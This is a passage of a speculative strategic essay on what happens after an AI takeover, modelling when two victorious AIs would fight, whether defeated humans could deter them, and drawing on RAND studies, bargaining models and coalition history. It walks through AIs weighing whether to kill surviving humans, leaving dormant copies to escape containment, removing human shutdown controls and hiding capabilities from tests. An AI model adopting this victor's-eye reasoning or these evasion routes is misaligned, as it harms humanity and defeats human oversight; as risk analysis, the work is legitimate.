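Officials and experts who rehearsed such a crisis were no more hopeful than Vermeer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. Many participants said that current capabilities would not be enough. They thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Opinions voiced in an exercise are weak evidence about what is technically possible, but these participants were imagining a country with its government, army and intelligence services intact, all of which defeated humans would lack.

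### Survival without the power to do harm

Vermeer and two RAND colleagues also studied whether AI could kill everyone. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Vermeer writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that they found extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

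The team considered extinction plausible through engineered pandemics or the mass release of extremely potent greenhouse gases, but only if an AI worked at it deliberately and for a long time. The AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, get humans to help while hiding its plans, and keep going after society collapsed.

A successful takeover would remove most of these obstacles, because the victors would already control the physical systems and would no longer need to hide. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, similarly argues that conquerors rarely need to kill most of their opponents. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could then kill the rest by any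 means and at any speed. RAND's result is therefore better evidence that people would survive an attack than that they would survive AI rule afterwards.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, published by AISafety.info, describes an argument from a forecasting tournament on existential risk that some humans might survive. Many people already live in remote and harsh places, and an AI might not go out of its way to attack them if they posed no threat, but only as long as they didn't start to rebuild civilisation. AISafety.info doubts that they would survive the AI's industrial growth even if it didn't attack them.

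If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the Earth's land, there would be about one for every 190 square kilometres. They might farm and raise children without ever reaching a data centre. The people most likely to survive an attack live far from the infrastructure that AIs need, and few of them know how it works. The technicians who could do the most harm live close to it, and A and B would watch them first. A few hundred engineers inside A's power stations could be more dangerous than a million herders, so the number of survivors is a poor measure of the remaining threat.

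In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone, because humans would fight back rather than passively let an expanding AI industry kill them. Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagrees and gives more weight to outcomes in between. If Levin is right, a scattered remnant is one of the less likely results. A lasting threat would be most plausible if most people survived with their skills and perhaps much of their equipment, unless they survived because they were easy to control.

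### Building or reviving another AI

Soares warns in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a small group of survivors might be dangerous if it could build a powerful AI of its own. The group would need hardware, energy and knowledge, though more of one could partly make up for a shortage of another.

As an invented example, if training a powerful AI took 100,000 chips running for 100 days, a hidden group with 1,000 chips would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If the group knew methods that cut the computation to a hundredth, it would need only 100 days. With cooling, 1,000 chips might draw a megawatt, about as much as several hundred homes, and nearly all of it would become heat that A and B could look for. Chips and power supplies are hard to hide, but people can carry knowledge of better methods in their heads. If they remember or discover such methods, they would need fewer chips, so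 A and B would have to search more thoroughly.

Reviving an existing AI would be easier than training a new one. A finished model is a set of files that fits on a few storage drives, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI under containment might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices, to restart when people relaxed their controls. People could hide copies of an older AI from A and B in the same way. But an old copy would probably be weaker than A or B, and people would have no guarantee that it shared their aims, so it might side with B.

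If defeated humans could build another AI, that could alarm the victors more than armed resistance would. The victors can repair a sabotaged power line, but a new AI could copy itself, improve its own design and turn their robots against them. Waiting for its first attack might be fatal, and the victors would know from their own victory how quickly a new AI can overtake its makers.

The newcomer would start far behind, though. If A had a million times as much computing power and both doubled theirs at the same rate, the newcomer would never catch up. Even if A stopped growing, the newcomer would need twenty doublings to match it. It would have to steal A's hardware or find a much better design. Its chances would be best soon after the takeover, while A still ran on hardware and software that humans had designed and understood, and would shrink as A replaced them.

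One AI might be unable to contain this danger alone, however strong it was. If B held half the planet, A could not search that half without B's consent, and people working there could build an AI that threatened both. A and B would therefore both have a reason to inspect the whole planet together. Of the human capabilities considered so far, this one gives the best case for a containment coalition. But joint inspections would also let B see inside A's data centres, and A could never be sure that B had reported everything it found, since B might prefer to keep a captured AI for itself.

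### What people might have hidden

Defeated humans could fairly easily conceal anything small that gives off no heat or signal, such as stored software, written instructions and a few weapons. People in ordinary jobs could also hide their skills and loyalties fairly easily. A large computing site or a weapon that needed a maintenance crew would be much harder to hide.

People might also have planted flaws in the AIs' hardware or software before the takeover. Gruetzemacher recommends that societies prepare physical shutdown controls for energy systems and hardware locks that stop autonomous machines from acting without human authorisation. A and B would presumably remove every such device they knew about. An undocumented one might survive, but it would be useless if everyone who knew how to trigger it had died.

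Victors cannot easily prove that the defeated have no hidden capabilities left, a problem that also arose in past disputes over hidden weapons. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that people have a dangerous capability it hasn't found. It runs a search that would find nine out of ten such capabilities, and finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1.1%, and after another, independent search to about 0.11%. But suppose a tenth of hidden capabilities are of a kind that the AI's searches can never detect. Then the chance won't fall below about 1.1%, however often it searches. An AI willing to tolerate a risk of only one in a thousand would need a different method of searching.

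Better surveillance would reduce the doubt by exposing more kinds of hiding place. Heat sensors and electricity meters could reveal working computers, and AIs that followed people's conversations and purchases could notice a group gathering parts. Confining people to settlements would shrink the area to search. A could also examine its own code line by line and replace human-built machines, along with any flaws in them. The doubt would also shrink over time as chips failed, weapons corroded and the people who hid them died, though those people might teach their children what they knew.

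The remaining suspicion probably would not bring A and B closer. If A found a hidden store of chips in B's territory, it could not tell whether B had missed the store or protected it. If A suspected a flaw in its own software, it would have a strong reason not to tell B, because B could exploit the same flaw. A would therefore probably search alone for flaws planted by humans, even though such a flaw may be the most dangerous thing they could leave behind.

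The table rates each capability for each degree of human defeat. The ratings are rough judgements based on the assessments above. If everyone is dead, only automatic devices and programs already running could still do harm.

| Capability | People free but powerless | People confined to settlements | Scattered survivors | Could one AI contain it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding labour | Strong until AIs are self-sufficient, then fading | Weaker, because guards can coerce workers | None | Probably, once it needs few workers |
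| Sabotage and armed resistance | Frequent local damage | Occasional damage, mostly by workers inside AI sites | Rare raids | Yes |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Very unlikely without an overlooked weapon | Almost none | Almost none | Yes, if it controls the weapons |
| Internet shutdown | Local cuts only | Almost none | A few local cuts | Yes |
| Specialised AI | Possible, with uncertain effect | Possible through workers with computer access | Unlikely without working computers | Perhaps, but harder on networks it shares with B |
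| Building a new AI | Possible with hidden chips and power | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Only in territory it can search |
| Reviving a stored AI | Possible with a small computing site | Unlikely without help from outside | Possible for a group with power and chips | Only in territory it can search |
| Flaws planted in the AIs' systems | Possible | Possible if a worker can trigger them | Possible but hard to trigger | Probably, and it has reason to keep B out |

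## A calculation of how dangerous humans would have to remain

The small model below gives a rough idea of how dangerous defeated humans would have to be to stop one AI from attacking the other. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and uses numbers chosen for convenience to show which quantities matter and how they interact.

### One decision by the stronger AI

Suppose A is stronger than B today but expects to weaken relative to B, because B is building factories faster. A must choose between attacking B now and keeping the peace. The prize is everything the two AIs took from humanity, with its total value set to 1.

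If A attacks, it wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction c of the prize. With no humans around, attacking would be worth p(1 − c), the expression Powell uses for the value of a war. But if the AIs fight, there is a probability q that humans recover and take everything. A keeps its winnings only if that doesn't happen, so attacking is worth p(1 − c)(1 − q).

If A keeps the peace, it ends up with a share s of the prize, which is less than its present strength could win. Humans might recover even against united AIs, and r is the chance of that. Peace is therefore worth s(1 − r), and A attacks when

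p(1 − c)(1 − q) > s(1 − r)

As a base case, suppose A has a 70% chance of winning (p = 0.7), war destroys a fifth of the prize (c = 0.2), A's later share is 0.4, and humans have no chance against united AIs (r = 0). If humans were harmless, A would attack, because attacking would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is more than 0.4. Peace holds only if q is at least about 0.29. That is a lot to expect of people who have already lost the planet, given Vermeer's doubts about what even an undefeated United States could do.

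Peace is harder to keep if humans are also dangerous to united AIs. If r is 0.05, peace is worth only 0.38 to A, and A will keep it only if q is at least about 0.32. If humans would recover half the time whether or not the AIs fought, attacking would be worth 0.28 to A and peace 0.20. A would attack even though humans were very dangerous, because keeping B as an ally would not reduce the danger.

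Humans deter A from breaking with B only to the extent that a split would make them more dangerous, so the human capabilities that matter most for the coalition are those that work only while the AIs are distracted. For example, a hidden group training its own AI might have no chance against joint inspections of the whole planet, but a fair chance once A and B started shooting down each other's sensors. A workers' strike would probably hurt the AIs about as much in peace as in war, so it would do less to keep them together.

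The amount that war destroys also matters a great deal. If war destroys 40% of the prize, attacking is worth 0.42 to A before it accounts for the humans, and a q of about 0.05 is enough to keep the peace. Once c is above about 0.43, A has no reason to attack even if every human is dead. A modest human threat could therefore prevent war between AIs that already have almost enough reason to leave each other alone. It would be much less likely to restrain an AI that expected to win with little destruction.

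### How large a share A can expect

The result also depends on s. The base case sets it at 0.4 by assuming that A's chance of beating B will fall to 50% and that B makes the offers. A could then get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by fighting, so B need leave it no more than that. In Powell's version of the problem, the weakening side, here A, makes the offers and concedes only what the rising side could get by fighting. A would then keep 0.6, which is more than the 0.56 it could expect from attacking now, and peace would need no human threat. If A expected an even split, q would have to be about 0.11.

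The effect of more destructive wars is less certain than it looks, for the same reason. If war destroys 40% of the prize, A's later threat to fight is also weaker, so B could cut A's share from 0.4 to 0.3. The required q would then rise back to 0.29.

B could use the human threat in the same way. If humans are still dangerous when B sets A's share, A would risk losing everything to them if it resisted, so B could offer A only 0.4 × (1 − q). If q is 0.3, that offer is 0.28, while attacking now would be worth about 0.39. A would attack at any q below 1, because the danger from humans would reduce the value of peace as much as the value of war. So a human threat restrains A only if something stops B from exploiting it later. For instance, A might keep physical control of its share, or humans might become harmless before B can press its demands.

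### Whether to kill the survivors

Suppose that A and B can kill everyone with little loss to themselves. With no humans left, q and r are both zero, and A attacks. B expects 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, from that war, compared with 0.6 from peace. If humans are dangerous enough to deter A from attacking, B has a reason to keep them dangerous, while A has a reason to kill them and then attack B.

The disagreement does not always arise. The table shows what each AI can expect with humans alive and with humans dead, assuming r is 0.05.

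| Case | While humans live | A's payoff, humans alive / dead | B's payoff, humans alive / dead | Who gains from killing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak humans (q = 0.1), cheap war (c = 0.2) | A attacks | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.24 | Both |
| Dangerous humans (q = 0.4), cheap war (c = 0.2) | Peace | 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.24 | Only A |
| Dangerous humans (q = 0.4), costly war (c = 0.5) | Peace | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.60 | Both |

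Humans have a protector only if they are strong enough to prevent a war that the AIs would otherwise fight. If they are too weak to prevent it, or if the AIs would keep the peace without them, they are only a nuisance to both sides. When humans do prevent a war, B would do better to keep them alive at any risk r to itself below 0.6, since 0.6(1 − r) is then greater than 0.24. B would also want them to be dangerous enough to exploit a war between the AIs, but not to beat both AIs together.

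Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied the same problem among members of a junta in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006). They found that a ruling group of three can be stable under majority rule but a group of two generally can't. In a group of three, the weaker of any two plotters can see that the other would turn on it next, so it refuses to help remove the third member. B would have the same reason not to help kill the humans.

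In that model, however, the stronger side always wins, so the weakest member protects the second strongest only if the two together are stronger than the strongest. If A has 49% of all power, B 48% and humans 3%, B and the humans can together beat A, but without the humans A can beat B. If A has 55%, it can beat B and the humans combined, so the humans can't protect B. Very weak humans could therefore protect B only if the two AIs were almost equal.

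Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, changed the model so that the stronger side usually wins but sometimes loses. They found that few groups of three are stable. When fighting uses up no resources, the last two members go to war even if their relative strength isn't changing, except in one case where neither gains nor loses by it. This supports the expectation that A would attack once the humans were gone.

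Polborn and Polborn also give an example in which the destruction caused by war leaves the weakest player worse off. Three players hold 50%, 40% and 10% of the power, and they stay at peace if war destroys nothing. If war destroys part of the prize, and more of it when the sides are evenly matched, the strongest player attacks the weakest. The middle player lets this happen because it knows that a war between the two survivors would be too destructive to start. Likewise, if A and B could each do enough damage to deter the other, B would no longer need to protect humans.

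B might also be unable to protect the survivors. A could kill the people in its own territory without B's consent, and B would have to guard the rest closely enough to keep them from rebelling against B. A would probably take B's refusal to disarm the survivors as a sign that B was preparing to use them against A.

### When humans take sides

If humans fought for B and lowered A's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, attacking would be worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to A, which is no better than peace. This holds even if humans had no chance of recovering anything for themselves. Shifting the odds of a war between two AIs by twenty percentage points would still be hard for humans, but they might manage it from inside A's power stations, even with no hope of running the world again.

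Humans could also fight for A. If they raised its chance of winning to 80%, attacking would be worth 0.64 to A, and the remaining humans would need a q of about 0.38 to deter it. Their q would probably be lower than before, since the people helping A might be the ones it would otherwise have had to fear.

In Polborn and Polborn's model, the third player never joins the stronger of two fighters, because it would be risking death in the first fight to help the more dangerous opponent reach the second. The third player either helps the weaker fighter or waits, and a very weak third player always waits.

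Suppose that A has 55% of total power, B 35% and humans 10%, and that each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to the square of its power. Humans who stay out of the war between A and B have about a 4.5% chance of winning in the end. That falls to 3.0% if they join B and 2.5% if they join A. Joining B can be the better choice if humans are much stronger and differences in power affect the outcome more. If A has 45%, B 30% and humans 25%, and chances are proportional to the cube of power, humans have about a 24% chance if they join B, compared with 20% if they stay out.

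This casts doubt on recruitment, because a defeated humanity would be far closer to the weak bystander than to a player with a quarter of all power. But the model assumes that a bystander survives the first fight at full strength. Humans who expected the winner to kill them anyway might do better to trade their help for weapons or shelter.

### A threat that fades

Humans would probably become less dangerous. One reason, given in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), is that the same amount of damage matters less to an AI as its output grows. Suppose that humans can wreck 60 power stations a year. If A has 100 stations, it loses 60% of them. If A's total doubles every year, it loses 30% the next year and 15% the year after. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that human destructive power grows more slowly than AI output, but this seems likely after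 a takeover, when the AIs control nearly all investment.

If q starts at 0.6 and halves every year, it falls below the required 0.29 after about 1.1 years. From then on, A would do better by attacking than by settling for its later share. If its advantage over B lasted, A might still wait for humans to weaken further.

But that advantage is fading too. If A's chance of beating B falls steadily from 70% to 50% over two years, A never has a good moment to attack. After one year, attacking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34, and after two years it is worth about the same. If the fall takes four years, A still has a 60% chance after two, and attacking is then worth about 0.41, just enough to make war attractive. In this sketch, humans have to stay dangerous only until B has caught up. A quick shift in power usually makes war more likely, but here it is safer because it ends before the human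 threat has gone.

The AIs would presumably foresee this, which could make the coalition break sooner. Suppose that A keeps its advantage and B expects it to attack after two years. If B waits, it can expect 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 0.20. If attacking first raises B's chance of winning from 30% to 45%, B can expect 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.25, by striking after one year. B therefore attacks a year before A would have, while humans are still dangerous enough to deter A. The underlying problem, which Powell describes, is that an AI that doesn't strike first gives its rival the chance to do so.

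This reasoning doesn't imply that war would break out at the start. With q at 0.6, attacking immediately is worth only about 0.22 to A and 0.14 to B, and each would do better to wait, even if it expected the other to attack a year later. If attacking first gave no advantage, B would have no reason to attack early.

### When A has to guess

A does not know q, because humans may have capabilities it hasn't found. In this model it can use its average estimate. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that humans have a hidden capability that would raise q to 0.6, and that otherwise they are harmless. Its average is 0.30, just enough to keep A from attacking. An unsuccessful search for weapons could then end the coalition. If A finds nothing and lowers the chance of a hidden capability to 40%, its average drops to 0.24 and it attacks.

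A weaker suspicion would not be enough in the base case. If A saw a one-in-ten chance of a weapon certain to bring humans victory, its average estimate of their chance of winning would be only 0.1. The same suspicion would be more than enough if war destroyed 40% of the prize and A's share stayed at 0.4.

A would also have trouble learning the truth from anyone else. Fearon points out that states sometimes exaggerate their strength to get a better deal and sometimes hide it to avoid becoming a target or to keep an attack a surprise. Humans would have strong reasons to hide theirs, because A might kill them if it knew what they could do. If they looked harmless, A might attack B and give them an opening. Mohseni finds a similar problem with tests of AI systems. If humans would stop any highly capable AI they knew about, such systems may all hide their ability, and a poor test result then proves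 little. Likewise, A would learn little from seeing that humans seemed weak.

B has the opposite incentive and wants A to believe that humans are dangerous. A knows this, so it would have little reason to believe a warning alone. In Fearon's model, statements that involve no sacrifice or risk do not change what the other side does, because anyone would say whatever worked best. B would have to back up its warning with a sacrifice or risk, for example by opening its territory to inspection or handing over a captured weapon that it could have used itself.

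Such gaps in knowledge have contributed to real wars. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Fearon attributes much of the difference to Japan's better knowledge of both armies, and Russia's confidence led it to refuse a compromise. A could likewise attack B if it wrongly believed that humans were no longer a threat, so a real human threat would protect the coalition only if A believed in it.

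### Allies who already distrust each other

In Niou and Zeigler's model, two allies face an outsider, and each of the three divides its resources between production and fighting. A side's chance of winning is its share of all spending on fighting, and the winners take what the losers haven't spent on fighting. The allies also have a chance v of fighting each other.

Distrust makes the allies stronger against the outsider. Each ally is tempted to leave the fighting to its partner, but fear of betrayal makes it less willing to go unarmed. If all three players start with equal resources, the allies' chance of winning is 44% when they trust each other completely, 56% when v is one half, and 67% when they are certain to fight. The outsider's payoff falls from about 0.31 to 0.20 and then to 0.11. The allies also do better with some distrust than with none, as long as v is below one half.

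The allies need not spend equal shares of their resources on fighting. In one example, the stronger ally starts with 46% of all resources, the weaker with 29% and the outsider with 25%. When v is one half, the stronger ally spends 35% of its resources on fighting and the weaker ally nearly 45%. If A and B behaved like this, B would spend a larger share of its resources on arms than A, even though B is the one that benefits from keeping humans dangerous.

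Niou and Zeigler's result could therefore be a reason to doubt that the human threat would last. If A and B arm because they distrust each other and use some of those weapons to suppress humans, q falls and A loses its reason for restraint. But the human threat doesn't affect v, whose value Niou and Zeigler choose, so their model can't show whether fear of humans would keep A and B at peace. The model in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* can.

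Niou and Zeigler also assume that neither ally joins the outsider if the alliance breaks up, though they acknowledge that the outsider would have an incentive to recruit one. They suggest, without modelling it, that merely expecting victory might make an alliance collapse, much as B might strike early when it sees the human threat fading.

### More AIs, binding deals and repeated dealings

Suppose the coalition included a third AI, C. If C could take over from a winner weakened by the fight, it would restrain A from attacking B, as the humans do in the base case, and probably far more effectively. But A could offer C part of B's share, and C would then make an attack easier.

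Even a very weak fourth party could keep a group stable. Polborn and Polborn mention a group whose members have strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3, which is stable when the stronger side always wins. The three smaller members together have 21, just enough to stop the largest. If the smallest disappears, the middle two have only 18 together, and the largest can remove them both. Humans could be that smallest member, but only if the AIs' strengths happened to be this finely balanced.

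The calculation also assumes that A and B cannot make enforceable deals. If B could bind itself to leave A 0.57 of the prize for good, A would have no reason to attack. B would keep 0.43, far more than the 0.24 it could expect from a war, and neither would need a human threat to keep the peace. Mohseni's model has a similar result for people deciding whether to stop AI development before it leaves them weak. If the AI can commit to giving them a share later, they don't need to stop development, which would be wasteful. Mohseni thinks an enforcement device is most likely to work if the parties set it up while the weakening side still has leverage, and warns that the stronger side may later find a way around it. A should therefore insist on a guarantee from B at once.

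A also makes only one decision here, but real AIs would deal with each other repeatedly. A might then refrain from attacking B to protect its reputation, though a reputation for honesty would matter little once A had destroyed the only other party able to punish it. Fearon notes that repeated dealings can make easily faked statements believable, so A might learn to trust B's warnings about humans if earlier ones had proved correct.

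The risk of leaving humans alive would also grow over time. A 5% chance of a human recovery each year becomes about 40% over ten years and passes 60% after about eighteen. In the base case, 60% is the most risk B could accept if it counted only who held the prize at the end. If the humans stayed alive for longer than about eighteen years, B too would have done better to let them die and take its chances against A.

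## Comparative studies of allies that turned on each other

In the calculation above, a defeated enemy keeps the victors at peace with each other only if it would become much more dangerous once they fell out. Political scientists have looked for a similar effect in real coalitions. In *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, the work closest to the case of A and B, Julianne Phillips and Scott Wolford ask why some war-winning coalitions ended in war between the partners and others did not.

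### War-winning coalitions since 1815

Phillips and Wolford start with a model of the commitment problem among victors, who together deter a defeated side that wants to overturn the postwar settlement. If the defeated side is strong, a rising victor needs its partners for its own safety, so they have reason to believe its promises.

This matters for the calculation, where the human threat restrained A only if something stopped B from exploiting that threat later. Sometimes the threat itself can stop B. As an invented example, suppose B is growing faster and has promised to leave A 0.45 of the prize. Once stronger, B could force A down to 0.35, but this would end their joint guard over the humans and raise the humans' chance of recovering from 5% to 25%. B can expect 0.55 × 0.95, or 0.52, from keeping its promise and 0.65 × 0.75, or 0.49, from breaking it, so it keeps the promise. A can then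 expect 0.43 from peace, slightly more than the 0.42 it could expect from attacking at once on the same terms as in the base case, with the same 25% chance of a human recovery, so A keeps the peace. If a quarrel raised the humans' chance only to 15%, B would gain by breaking its promise, and A would foresee this and attack.

The record since 1815 fits the model. Phillips and Wolford find that shifts in power within a coalition are associated with a higher probability of war between former partners, but only when the defeated side is not too powerful.

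To test such a claim, researchers need to measure national strength. Studies of war usually use an index from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on wars and states. The index averages a state's share of the world total for six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. With such an index, researchers can measure a power shift as a change in the partners' scores relative to each other, and can compare the loser's score with theirs.

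Such an index would be misleading after an AI takeover. If humans kept all the world's people and cities but had no industry, energy or armed forces, they would have the full share of two of the six measures and score one third. If A and B split the other four measures equally, they would also score one third each. The three would look evenly matched, even though the humans might be unable to harm anyone. For the finding to apply to AIs, "powerful" has to mean able to take back what was lost. A defeated humanity would almost certainly be weak by that standard, so the finding implies that power shifts between A and B would be dangerous.

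Those shifts could also be much faster than any between states. Suppose two allied states start with equal economies, and one grows by 4% a year and the other by 2%. After ten years, the faster-growing one accounts for 55% of their joint output. If A doubled in size every year and B every ten months, B would rise from 50% to 57% of their joint strength in two years.

### What twenty-six coalitions can show

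Twelve coalitions out of twenty-six is 46%. The same few great powers belonged to many of these coalitions, so they are not a random sample. If they were a random sample from a larger population, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 65%.

The rate may also exaggerate the danger for a coalition of two. Phillips and Wolford count a coalition as broken if any two of its members later fought. A coalition of ten contains 45 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 2% chance of fighting, the chance that at least one pair fought would be about 60%. A and B are only one pair. But members of a large coalition can restrain one another, and A and B would have no third member to restrain them.

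Testing the result about defeated enemies takes more data than estimating the overall rate, because it requires comparing the effect of power shifts under two conditions. Suppose thirteen of the coalitions had beaten a weak enemy, and war between partners followed in five of the seven with a large power shift and in two of the six without one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Researchers can get more observations by following each pair of former partners year by year, but the years are not independent, and dozens of the pairs can come from a single world war.

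The small number of cases also makes it hard to interpret why power shifts showed no effect among coalitions with strong enemies. A strong enemy may have kept the partners at peace, or there may have been too few such cases to detect an effect. Victors who left their enemy strong may also have usually fought for limited aims, which may have given them less to quarrel about.

The finding still deserves some weight, because Phillips and Wolford derived it from a model instead of picking it out of the data afterwards. It is decent evidence that a strong loser can help hold victors together, but much weaker evidence of how strong the loser has to be. None of the twenty-six coalitions had beaten everyone else on Earth, so there were always other states that might join a quarrel between the victors or profit from it. The presence of those states could also have restrained the victors.

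Wolford's earlier article *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017) is about coalitions that win wars and the peace that follows. A state that wins alone has to enforce its terms only on the loser, but coalition partners must also hold each other to their agreement about the spoils. If humans could no longer resist, A and B would have little trouble enforcing terms on them, but would still have to hold each other to their own agreement.

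Allies may begin to quarrel over the spoils before they have won. *Speaking with one voice* (Min 2022) compares a wartime coalition to a group hunting a stag. Hunters who have closed in on the stag are more likely to continue, but they may also race one another to kill it and take the best meat. Min makes this point in passing, and his findings concern when coalition members negotiate with the enemy. He also scores coalitions from two centuries of wars on how unevenly their members contributed. A score of 1 means that one member did everything, and two equal partners would score 0.5. The median is 0.66, so the typical coalition had a member that did well over an equal share. A and B might be unusual in this respect. If they were equals, they would lack the dominant leader that Walt credits with keeping some alliances alive.

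### How badly beaten states behave

Phillips and Wolford's result matters for humanity only if the losers can become dangerous again. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (August 2026) distinguishes limited defeats from what it calls absolute outcomes, in which the victor replaces the loser's government or the losing state ceases to exist. States that suffered an absolute outcome were less likely to use force again. When they did get into disputes, these tended to be with an opponent other than the state that had defeated them.

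An AI takeover would be a more absolute outcome than any of these, so the first result suggests that humans would be less dangerous than an ordinary defeated state. According to the study, the lull comes from a loss of capacity and should be brief, after which the loser is ready to fight again. But a state whose government has fallen to a foreign power usually still has its people, its land and much of its industry. Humans might have no industry, and the AIs could stop them from rebuilding it. A recovery that took thirty years would also come too late to restrain the AIs if the balance of power among them had shifted within two years.

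The second result would be a problem for a containment coalition, which needs the losers to threaten all the victors. If A installed a human administration in its half of the world, that administration would depend on A for its position and might come to regard B as the enemy. B would then have to worry about A's humans, while A would have much less to fear from them. Humans could therefore remain dangerous without uniting the AIs.

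These results do not prove that crushing an enemy makes it peaceful. *Territorial Wars and Absolute Outcomes* argues that victors impose absolute defeats, which destroy the loser, only when they are far stronger than the loser and cannot trust it to keep a bargain. The states that suffered such defeats were therefore probably already weak, and might have stayed quiet after a milder defeat too. A and B would also be far stronger than humanity and unable to trust its surrender.

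Barnhart (2021), in *The Consequences of Defeat*, appears to find the opposite: recently defeated states are more likely to start disputes than victorious or undefeated ones. Both findings can be true, because Barnhart compares losers with everyone else, while the 2026 study compares badly beaten losers with other losers. Defeat may generally make states more aggressive, but a crushing defeat may leave them unable to act on that aggression. Barnhart's explanation involves the pursuit of status and morale. If people react the same way to an AI takeover, they will have plenty of motive to fight back, but not necessarily the means.

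### Rebels who fight each other before they win

Comparisons of victorious coalitions leave out allies who fell out too early to win. Civil wars are a better place to find such allies, because several rebel groups often fight the same government and sometimes fight each other while it is still in power.

Pischedda (2018), in *Wars within Wars*, asks why rebel groups would fight each other when their common enemy is usually stronger than any of them. He regards these fights as calculated, and most likely between groups from the same ethnic community. Such groups want to recruit and govern the same people, so each one's growth threatens the other. The winner can also expect to take over the loser's fighters and supplies, which may help it against the government, so a rebel leader can attack an ally as part of the war against the common enemy.

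Pischedda identifies two situations in which one rebel group attacks another. A window of opportunity opens when a group can destroy a rival with few losses and become the only rebel force that matters. Spatafora, in a review of Pischedda's book *Conflict Among Rebels*, explains that an overwhelming threat from the government usually suppresses this ambition, and that a strong group acts on it when the threat is less acute. A window of vulnerability opens when a group is rapidly losing ground to its rival. It may then attack despite the prospect of heavy losses, because it expects a later fight to be worse. The group is in the same position as Fearon's declining state, except that it and its rival still face a common enemy.

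Pischedda bases the theory on insurgencies in Iraqi Kurdistan and in Eritrea and Tigray, both then part of Ethiopia. He interviewed former rebel leaders for the Ethiopian cases.

The Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF) took up arms against Ethiopia in 1961. Several groups broke away from it around 1970, and some of them later formed the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF). The ELF attacked the breakaway groups in 1972. The fighting lasted until late 1974, when Ethiopia's new military government was preparing to send more troops to Eritrea. In early 1975 the rivals attacked the city of Asmara together. By 1980 the government had failed several times to capture the EPLF's mountain base. The two fronts went to war again that year, and in 1981 the EPLF drove the ELF into Sudan. Ethiopian forces still held Eritrea's main towns and would stay for another ten years.

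The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) began its revolt in February 1975 and destroyed a smaller Tigrayan rival before the end of that year. In 1978 it expelled the army of a left-wing Ethiopian party from Tigray province. The TPLF was still a small guerrilla force then, and the government it was fighting was receiving large shipments of Soviet arms.

The Kurdish leader Mustafa Barzani agreed to a ceasefire with Baghdad in February 1964, and within months he had driven a rival faction of his Kurdistan Democratic Party into Iran. The party fought the newer Patriotic Union of Kurdistan in 1978, when both were trying to revive a revolt that had collapsed in 1975. The two parties fought a longer war from 1994 to 1998. By then the Iraqi army had withdrawn from most of the Kurdish region and American and allied aircraft were keeping Iraqi planes away, but Saddam Hussein was still in power.

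The ceasefire of 1964 and the protected zone of the 1990s fit the idea that allies turn on each other when the common enemy presses them less. The joint attack on Asmara fits the converse, that allies cooperate when the enemy presses them more. The fighting of 1978 is less clear, because both Kurdish parties were weak and the Iraqi government was not. The theory has one window in which strong groups attack their allies and another in which declining groups do, so it could explain many wars after the fact. It is therefore most convincing where independent evidence shows what rebel leaders believed at the time.

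Pischedda also tests statistically the theory's prediction that rebel groups from the same ethnic community fight each other more often than groups from different ones. The book applies the theory to Lebanon, Sri Lanka and Syria as well. Spatafora thinks it offers plenty of evidence for the theory, but he finds the case studies and the statistics less well integrated than Pischedda claims. The statistical test covers which groups fight but not when. The evidence on timing, which matters more for A and B, comes mainly from the case studies.

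These wars began long before the common enemy was beaten. In an AI coalition, A could likewise attack B once humans were losing but still held some countries. That would not necessarily save the humans. The EPLF and the TPLF both eliminated their rivals before defeating the Ethiopian government in 1991. But the Tamil Tigers, who destroyed a rival Tamil group in 1986, lost to the Sri Lankan government in 2009. Infighting gives the common enemy time and opportunities, but it can also leave that enemy facing one better-organised opponent.

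Rivalry may even help a coalition win. *In the Shadow of Rivalry* (Zeigler, 2013) examines alliances between rebel groups in civil wars from 1944 to 2001. Rebels were more likely to win when their alliances were competitive, which fits Zeigler's model with Niou, in which distrustful allies arm more heavily. These wars were also more likely to restart, regardless of how they had first ended. The renewed wars were not necessarily between the allies, so this is only indirect evidence about victors turning on each other.

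If the result applies to AIs, rivalrous coalitions would be more common among the victors than among AI coalitions in general. Suppose half of all possible AI coalitions were rivalrous, and that rivalrous coalitions beat humanity 60% of the time and harmonious ones 40% of the time. Then 60% of the victorious coalitions would be rivalrous. An AI that had just helped win a takeover therefore could not treat the success as proof that its partner was trustworthy.

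### When survival is no longer at stake

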